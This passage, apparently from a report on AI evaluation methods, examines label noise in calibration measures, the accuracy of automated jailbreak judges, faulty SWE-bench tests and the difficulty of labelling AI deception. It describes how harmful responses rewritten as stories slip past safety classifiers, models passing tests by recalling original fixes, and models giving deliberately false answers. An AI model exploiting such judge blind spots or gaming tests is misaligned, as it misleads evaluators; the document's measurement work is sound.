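Hanada and Futami used the same corrected labels for recalibration. They trained six kinds of classifier on four public datasets, including ACSIncome (US census data on income) and MEPS (a survey of medical spending). Two to four simulated annotators, with error rates from 2% to 30%, then labelled each held-out item. The table gives ECE in points, measured against the datasets' original labels. "Fixed bins" means replacing each confidence score with the average label in its bin.

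| Dataset | Before | Temperature, noisy labels | Temperature, corrected | Fixed bins, noisy labels | Fixed bins, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating on the noisy labels made calibration worse in seven of these eight cases, and nearly doubled the ECE on ACSIncome. With the correction, recalibration improved calibration in every case except temperature scaling on MEPS, where it still made calibration worse. A single temperature can only move all predictions towards 50% or away from it, so it may worsen calibration in some bins while improving it in others. The fitting also minimises log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a lower log loss doesn't guarantee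 a lower ECE.

The simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumption by design. Real people may not, so Hanada and Futami also tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, each with an original label and labels from three other people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and took the confidence scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows ECE in points, measured in three ways.

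| Version of the model | Original labels | Average of the three people | Corrected ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before recalibration | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Fixed bins, noisy labels | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Fixed bins, corrected labels | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

A developer with only the three people's labels would conclude that ordinary recalibration had cut the ECE by more than four fifths, but the ECE had doubled when measured against the original labels. The recalibrated model had learned to predict what share of people would *say* "animal", which is a sensible target only if their disagreement matters in itself. The corrected ECE got the direction right both times without using the original labels.

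This is encouraging, but telling a frog from a truck is easy, and people's mistakes on it are probably mostly slips. An earlier study of the same images, with all ten classes, found that the errors depended on what was in the picture, but nobody checked whether this holds with two classes.

Correcting for label errors with badly estimated error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Penso found this with a chest X-ray dataset in which more than 60% of the images belong to a "no finding" class. With 5% of labels wrong, temperature scaling that ignored the errors gave a calibration error of 5.9%. Correcting with the true error rates gave 4.3%, but correcting with estimated rates gave 12.8%. Penso attributes this to the imbalance between classes, which makes the error rates hard to estimate. With 20% of labels wrong, correcting with estimated rates gave a lower calibration error (7.3%)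 than ignoring the errors (12.0%).

### What the audit of Humanity's Last Exam found

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error for each model alongside its accuracy. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models had calibration errors above 70%, but cautions against treating this figure as a hallucination rate. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

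Zhai and colleagues measured both calibration and accuracy before and after correcting the test. The table gives the calibration errors, in points, for the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original → verified | Revised questions, original → verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 → 46 | 70 → 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
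| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 66 → 57 | 79 → 44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

Across the whole test, calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as accuracy rose, as expected for overconfident models whose stated confidence stayed almost the same.

A wrong answer key can't affect a model's confidence, since the model never sees the key, but a badly worded question can. Zhai and colleagues therefore compared confidence on the original and repaired versions of badly worded questions. Average confidence was higher on the repaired versions for every model, by 1.8 to 11.1 points. They suggest that low confidence could help to find faulty questions. This signal looks weak, given how confident the models were on the original versions. The repairs may also have raised confidence simply by making the questions clearer or more detailed. The paper's abstract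 also associates low confidence with wrong reference answers, but this comparison covers only faulty questions.

So the published calibration errors for these models were too high by at least several points, but most of the error remained after the audit. The 689 questions that the audit left uncertain can't explain the rest of Grok 4.1's error. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 100 points, so a root-mean-square error of 63 requires an average gap of at least 40. The uncertain questions are only about 28% of the test, so marking all of them correct would reduce the average gap by at most about 28 points. Claude Opus 4.6's remaining error is 32, and the same argument doesn't rule out that the uncertain questions could explain it.

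After the repairs, all seven models were better calibrated on the revised questions than on the test as a whole. The revised questions may suit the models better, or the rest of the test may still contain wrong answer keys. The repairs may also have favoured answers that models give confidently, since the auditors used models' answers as evidence. That would lower the calibration error whether or not the new answers were right.

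The effect of wrong answer keys also grows with a model's true accuracy. Suppose a quarter of a test's keys are wrong and always mark right answers as wrong. A model that truly answers 10% of questions correctly would lose only 2.5 points of measured accuracy, so the keys could add at most 2.5 points to its calibration error. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence would have a measured accuracy of 67.5%, and would look overconfident by 22.5 points.

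*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) is one of the few other studies that have tested how faulty labels affect measures of a language model's calibration. It flipped 10% to 30% of the reference labels to see whether label noise could explain its main finding, that some models show almost no ability to judge their own answers when the measure also requires good calibration. One model's score stayed near zero, at 0.019 to 0.023, at every noise level. A simpler measure of how well another model separates its right answers from its wrong ones fell gradually from 20.9 to 18.4. Random label noise is therefore unlikely to explain the near-zero scores, but independent flips can't reproduce the errors of a judge that is wrong more often on some kinds of answers than on others.

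### When errors go with confidence

The simple correction assumes that label errors are spread evenly across confidence levels, which is doubtful for difficult tests. A question that is hard for a model is often hard for the person who wrote the answer key, so label errors are probably more common where the model is least confident. Zhai and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, with models less confident on badly worded questions.

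In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers with 90% confidence, of which 450 are right, and 500 with 50% confidence, of which 250 are right. Errors in the answer key cause 70 of these 700 right answers, or 10%, to be marked wrong. The evaluator knows this overall rate and corrects for it by dividing the measured accuracy by 0.9.

| | 90% bin, measured | 50% bin, measured | Measured ECE | 90% bin, corrected | 50% bin, corrected | Corrected ECE |
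| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors spread evenly | 81% | 45% | 7 points | 90% | 50% | 0 points |
| All errors in the 50% bin | 90% | 36% | 7 points | 100% | 40% | 10 points |

In the second case the correction makes the ECE worse, although it still gives the right overall accuracy of 70%. It also wrongly suggests that the model should be *more* confident in its best answers. The measured ECE is 7 points in both cases, so an evaluator could not detect the problem from that figure.

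The direction of the bias depends on the type of labeling mistake and the confidence levels at which it occurs. If a lenient judge accepted 70 of the wrong answers in the 50% bin, the measured accuracy there would be 64%, and the model would look underconfident by 14 points. If the judge was lenient only towards wrong answers that the model gave confidently, it would hide the most harmful overconfidence.

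Hanada and Futami acknowledge that one shared correction may fail if error rates vary with the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which covers correcting judges' scores more generally, lists error rates that vary with item difficulty as a key direction for future work.

As with hallucination detectors, an evaluator can test the assumption by having people check a random sample of answers at each confidence level. In the example with all the errors in the 50% bin, about 50 of 100 checked answers from that bin would be right, and the key would have rejected about 14 of those 50. In the 90% bin, about 90 of 100 checked answers would be right, and the key would have rejected none of them. The sample of confident answers may need to be much larger, because the evaluator needs wrong answers to measure how often the judge is too lenient, and few confident answers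 will be wrong.

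## How accurately do automated judges count harmful answers?

Automated judges agree with people about nine times in ten in some tests but do little better than chance in others. They can overcount or undercount harmful answers. In one set of 596 responses, people judged 45% harmful, while the rates from four automated judges ranged from 3% to 53%.

### How a judge produces an attack success rate

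To test whether a model will help with harmful requests, testers send it a list of them. Models usually refuse such requests when they are worded plainly, so testers also send versions altered by an attack, or *jailbreak*, which is any method of getting around the refusals. A judge then labels each response. Testers compute the attack success rate in different ways. Some count every response separately, while others try each request many times and count it as a success if the judge flags any of the responses.

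*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares one trained classifier with three small language models prompted to act as judges. It tests them on 596 responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that has its own classifier. Three people had labelled each response. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and sensitivity that Gao reports.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | Attack success rate |
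| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |

The language models were usually right when they flagged a response, but two of them missed more than four fifths of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the models' prompts, and larger models might do much better. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it.

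Refusal-phrase rules and other simple patterns are still common. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Rules make up 82% of its built-in judges. Across about 23,000 responses from three models, Garak's default labels differed from those of a language model, Grok-4.1, on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

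Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2's labels as the reference, after checking that they agreed with a human annotator's on 93% of 200 responses. Garak's default judges were 72% accurate against these labels in those 22 categories and Grok was 89% accurate, although the defaults did better in four of them. In one category, the default judge was right only 2% of the time. It and GPT-5.2 must have applied nearly opposite definitions of success there, because random mistakes wouldn't produce a judge that becomes 98% accurate when every verdict is reversed.

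The paper also reports that Garak's scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. That figure is the share of responses on which Grok and the referee disagreed, so the success rate would be off by that much only if every disagreement were in the same direction.

### Willing to help, or actually useful?

Judges also differ because they define a harmful answer differently. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies often counted any response that did not open with a refusal phrase. In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues published StrongREJECT, which has its own judge, and showed that many reported successes were "empty" because the model had not refused but had said little that anyone could use. StrongREJECT's rubric gives refusals a zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are, so a vague answer that a phrase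 search would count as a full success gets a low score.

A model that gives instructions that would never work has complied with the request without providing usable help. Counting its answer as a success makes sense when an evaluation tests whether safety training prevented compliance, because a more capable model that complied as readily would be dangerous. It makes less sense when the evaluation measures how much this model could help a criminal today.

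Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whoever built the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers for *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judge had been built to detect.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. The lead author labelled 48 (4.6%) of the responses harmful. The lead author counted a response about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gave steps, even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The table shows four of the judges.

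| Judge | Harmful responses found, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal-phrase search | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI's moderation service came closest to 4.6%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It found just 13 of the 48 harmful responses. Many of the misses reflect a different definition of harm, since 23 of the 35 missed responses answered requests for misinformation, and the service has no category for that. Most of the false alarms look like mistakes. The service flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

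The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference too small to mean anything. Llama 3 looked more robust under the HarmBench classifier (1.9%, against 4.4% for Llama 2) but less robust under OpenAI Moderation (7.7%, against 3.5%). Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

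The success rate depends on the cutoff, even with one judge and one set of scores. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each response two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. When nine people labelled the same 40 responses, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on acceptance and 0.63 on practical help. People can evidently reach the same verdict for different reasons, which a single yes-or-no label would not record.

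### The coin-flip result

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic findings about judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, with and without attacks, and screened the responses with a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or higher counted as harmful. The labellers were told to ignore whether the information was accurate or would work, so their labels measure the models' willingness to comply.

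People judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses in this sample harmful, or 22%, even though unworkable instructions counted as harmful. The rest were false alarms. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. It also gives the total once as 6,442, but its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of these responses. Half of the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. On one model's responses, JailJudge's AUROC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

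These accuracy figures hold only for responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Nobody labelled the rest, because most were obvious refusals and reading them would have used up the budget. The study therefore can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. It also leaves out the easy cases that other judges would have scored well on.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 responses are harmful. A screening judge flags 900 of the harmful responses and 900 harmless ones. A second judge, which tends to be misled by the same features, flags 810 of those harmful responses and 720 of those harmless ones. Among the responses that the screening judge didn't flag, the second judge passes all 8,100 harmless ones and flags 10 of the 100 harmful ones. The second judge is therefore 91% accurate on all 10,000 responses but only 55% accurate on the 1,800 that the screening judge flagged.

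### How both studies can be right

The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's study, but its accuracy in Schwinn and colleagues' study was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. Screening probably explains much of the gap. The responses also differed. Gao used the set on which the developers had validated the classifier, while Schwinn and colleagues used newer models that write differently.

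The precision figures differ partly because a much larger share of responses was harmful in Gao's set than would be in most tests. If only 5% of responses were harmful, as in the earlier examples of rare harm, the classifier's precision would fall from 0.835 to about 0.24 with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Other evidence suggests that "coin flip" is too harsh a verdict on automated judges in general. Mu tested six judges on 400 responses, each labelled by three people, and on a separate set of 330 that contained no refusals. StrongREJECT's rubric, applied by a recent Qwen model, matched the human labels on 89.5% of the larger set and 93.0% of the smaller one, where obvious refusals can't have raised the score. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. However, JADES's developers made the larger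 set, and the developers of another of the six judges made the smaller one, so each set may fit its makers' idea of harm.

The way a judge is prompted seems to matter a lot. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested language models as judges, using a plain prompt, on StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses, 21% of which were successes. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.58. At least one judge did worse than flagging every response, which would have scored 0.35.

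### Why many tries collect false alarms

When one flagged response is enough to count a request as a success, every extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, which would be excellent by the standards of the studies above. A model that always responds harmlessly would still have a 1% chance of being marked as broken after 10 tries, 63% after 1,000, and more than 99.9% after 10,000. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 tries per request.

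In practice, a judge's mistakes are not independent, because it may misread many responses to one request and none to another. Extra tries also produce more real successes, so a high success rate after many tries may be accurate. Someone has to read the flagged responses to find out whether it is.

Some attacks use a judge's scores to guide their search, which can steer them towards responses that the judge misclassifies. In a study by Schwinn and colleagues, human readers did not find the responses clearly more harmful as the search went on. The screening may hide some early progress, though, because it removed most of the refusals that a search would start with.

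### Multiplying by precision

Schwinn et al. and Gao both recommend correcting the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge flags 60% of responses and 60% of the flagged ones are harmful, the corrected rate is 36%. For an attack with a reported rate of 90%, where the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 22.5%. In an example from Schwinn et al., the attack that makes the most tries had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

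The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the earlier notation, precision is θ·q1/p, where θ is the true rate, q1 the judge's sensitivity and p the reported rate, so

corrected rate = p × precision = θ·q1

The precision-corrected rate equals the true rate only if the judge finds every harmful response. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's study, the correction lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate. Gao notes that a precision correction can't fix the rate when the judge's main error is missing harmful responses.

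The precision also has to come from the same model and attack, since false alarms vary with both. When testers count requests rather than responses, multiplying by precision can overcorrect for attacks that produce many flagged responses per request, because it treats each successful request as if it depended on a single flagged response. With a precision of 22% and independent mistakes, ten flagged responses to the same request would have a 92% chance of including at least one that is harmful.

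For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one response to the next, because ten responses that all contain the same misleading phrase are little better evidence than one.

### When the judge misses harm

Writing style alone can cause a judge to miss harmful answers, which can make a model look safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

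Of 50 harmful responses, the HarmBench classifier missed 6 (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate did not rise, but it wrongly flagged more harmless responses when they were written as stories. Putting the responses in bullet points made little difference to any of the four classifiers.

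Two equally harmful models could therefore get different scores because of their writing style. The HarmBench classifier also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses when they were written as stories, 14% compared with 22% for the original responses. If two models each give harmful responses 20% of the time, and its error rates hold, the classifier would label 35% of responses harmful for a model that writes like the original responses and 24% for one that tells stories.

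Misses are also the main error in a test of leading commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the response passes three automated checks, on compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this procedure wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology it missed 33% of successful attempts.

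The leaderboard counts an attack as broadly effective in a field if the checks mark at least 75% of its attempts as successful. If the overall error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to reach that threshold. In biology, the checks would mark an average of 67% of attempts as successful for an attack that always worked. The testers found attacks that passed the threshold in biology on an earlier model, so the miss rate must differ between attacks. Still, an attack that works 80% of the time could easily fall below the threshold.

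The checks may also miss a larger share of harmful responses in ordinary testing than in the labelled sample. For the two models easiest to attack, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the checks had flagged and passed. The published error rates imply that more than a quarter of the passed responses in this part of the sample were harmful. If the checks flagged only one response in five in ordinary testing, and the proportions of harmful responses among those flagged and passed stayed the same, the checks would miss about half of all harmful responses.

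Across eight open models in Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the share of responses that the judge flagged as unsafe rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack, but for three of the larger models it fell. These models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to understand the responses, some of which were disguised or oddly formatted. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results.

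The published error rates for their judge also don't show how often it was wrong on the benchmark. On a labelled set of responses, it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of responses, yet it flagged only 11.1% and 18.7% in the benchmark. The safe responses in the labelled set must therefore have been much harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

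Developers publish similar comparisons between their own models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some written by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. When an automated judge labels the responses, such a comparison is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model.

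### Do several judges do better than one?

A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong according to the human labels. The judges' average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

The researchers also looked at responses that at least three of the four judges got wrong. When three judges were wrong, the fourth usually was too, with an accuracy of only 17% in one case. These responses may have been especially confusing, but the same pattern could appear if all four judges flag too much. Most of the responses that three judges get wrong would then be harmless, and the fourth would probably flag them as well. Under either explanation, a majority vote gives the wrong answer on these responses.

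In Erez and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three language models was 88.1% accurate when measured against the referee's labels. The best of the three was 89.3% accurate on its own, but the vote weighted all three equally.

Disagreement between judges is more useful for deciding which responses people should read. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight judges passed 918 of the 1,040 responses, and all eight flagged another 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses. A person who read only those 112, about a tenth of the total, would have found about four fifths of the harmful responses but missed any that all the judges had passed.

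Another option is to keep only the requests on which judges do well. Schwinn and colleagues kept 41 of their 100 requests, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same requests. The shorter test also covers less, so a model that refuses those 41 kinds of request but helps with the other 59 would get a perfect score.

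## What if the label measures the wrong thing, or has no single right value?

The formulas for labelling error assume that every item has a true label that a careful enough person could find. If so, an evaluator can check a judge against the true labels and adjust the score. That doesn't work if the labels accurately record something other than what the evaluator wants to know, if careful people disagree about an item, or if the model under test is more accurate than the people who label its answers.

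### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The classic case of a misleading proxy comes from medicine. US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Its developers had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care for sick people generally costs more, and costs are easy to find in billing records.

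The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the 97th percentile of its risk score, where the programme automatically referred patients, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same risk score would raise Black patients' share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

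An audit of the labels would have found no errors, because the billing records were accurate. A "high cost" label has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 when checked against the invoices, so the correction formula changes nothing. The label does have errors as a measure of illness, but the error rates differ between the two groups, so correcting with a single pair of rates would leave the bias in place. The team worked with the manufacturer to change the label instead. A version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

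### Software tests as a stand-in for working code

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes hidden unit tests, but these come from the change that a human developer originally made, so a different good fix may fail them.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. One task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used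 any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the test. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

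Models can also pass a faulty task by reproducing the original fix from memory, in which case the test measures what was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that its information about the parameter came from the software's release notes.

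Code can also pass tests without being ready to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, looked for this in two studies. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to use without changes.

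The small sample weakens that result, since only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough, there would still be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four fell short. The reviewers also counted missing tests and documentation as failures, and all four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Only one of the four got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each submission, while the original tasks had taken developers 1.3 hours on average.

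METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR treated this as a measure of noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

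After this adjustment, the approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others for breaking other code or not solving the reported problem.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI fixes for arbitrary reasons as often as they reject good human ones. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the AI fixes look worse by comparison. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI fixes.

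Maintainer approval is also a proxy. METR points out that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and try again, so the gap does not show that the agents are incapable of acceptable work. The better label depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Coding style matters little when testing whether an agent could write a working cyberattack, but it matters a great deal when forecasting how much AI will speed up software development, because people have to maintain the code afterwards.

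OpenAI and METR measured different things on different samples, so their results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI found faulty tests or descriptions in most of the tasks it audited. METR had maintainers read 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task. Even when a task has an unfair test, a particular fix for it can still be bad. OpenAI also picked tasks that were likely to have unfair tests, while METR's sample came from just three of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR's sample was also small enough that the true rate could be almost 20%.

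OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

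These faults can raise or lower scores. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another 24.7% were broken in other ways, mostly by unfair tests or misleading descriptions. An agent that failed all of that second group would score at most 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so at least 5% of the benchmark must be tasks it passed despite faults that should have made them very hard to pass. The model might have guessed the hidden requirements or memorized the original fixes, or the reviewers might have judged those tasks too strictly.

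Correcting for two error rates can't repair such a score. If the tests themselves define which fixes are correct, both error rates are zero, because rerunning the tests gives the same results. If engineers decide instead, the tests' sensitivity (the share of working fixes that pass) depends on the task and the model. On the "get_annotation" task, it is close to 1 for a model that remembers the original fix and close to 0 for one that solves the problem independently. In METR's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests with 60 to 63 fixes, so a single correction would treat them alike, even though GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

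### False statements as a stand-in for deception

Developers would like a detector that warns them when a model is trying to deceive them. To test one, they need examples of deception and honesty. A common method is to put a model in a situation that encourages lying and label its response deceptive if it contradicts something the model knows or was told. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such labels often don't show whether the model was trying to deceive.

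Smith and colleagues worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A false statement is weak evidence of this, because the model may be mistaken or may have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead without any idea of what its predator thinks. They mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. That model probably had no plan to make Alice believe anything in particular.

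Role-play is harder to rule out. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has a security breach to hide. The US president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a short story. MASK's labelling procedure would mark the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president. If it was playing a role, as an actor does on stage, its false answer wasn't a lie and the label would be wrong.

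They tested this by asking several Google models whether instructions like MASK's were likely to come up in real use. Most of the models found most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of real instructions. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". This doesn't prove that the model saw through the fiction when it gave the original answer, because the question itself could make it suspicious.

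A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong evidence could change its answer. The effect disappeared when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. When the model was playing one of MASK's characters, telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A labeller who compares the model's statements with its usual identity would call the Qwen answer a lie, but the model may have been reporting what it now had reason to believe.

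In another scenario, the user asked a question about modifying viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Because that explanation undercuts any deception, the wrong letter seems more likely to have been a way of refusing while still producing a letter.

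A label that groups different behaviours together can favour the wrong detector. In an invented example, a test contains 500 transcripts labelled "deceptive", of which 100 show strategic deception and 400 show role-play. One detector flags 90 of the strategic cases and 40 of the role-plays. Another reacts to the language of fiction, so it flags 380 role-plays but only 20 strategic cases. By the test's labels, the first has a sensitivity of 26% and the second 80%. For strategic deception, the behaviour that matters here, the first has a sensitivity of 90% and the second 20%.

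Nobody has a trusted set of transcripts known to show strategic deception, so evaluators can't estimate the labels' error rates. An evaluator who could identify the 100 strategic cases wouldn't need to correct the labels' errors statistically. Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds, including labeling a response deceptive only when the model states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning. Such a statement is convincing evidence, but this rule labels every unstated deception as honest. A detector that only looks for words about deceiving people would then score very well, and evaluators wouldn't learn whether it works on a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

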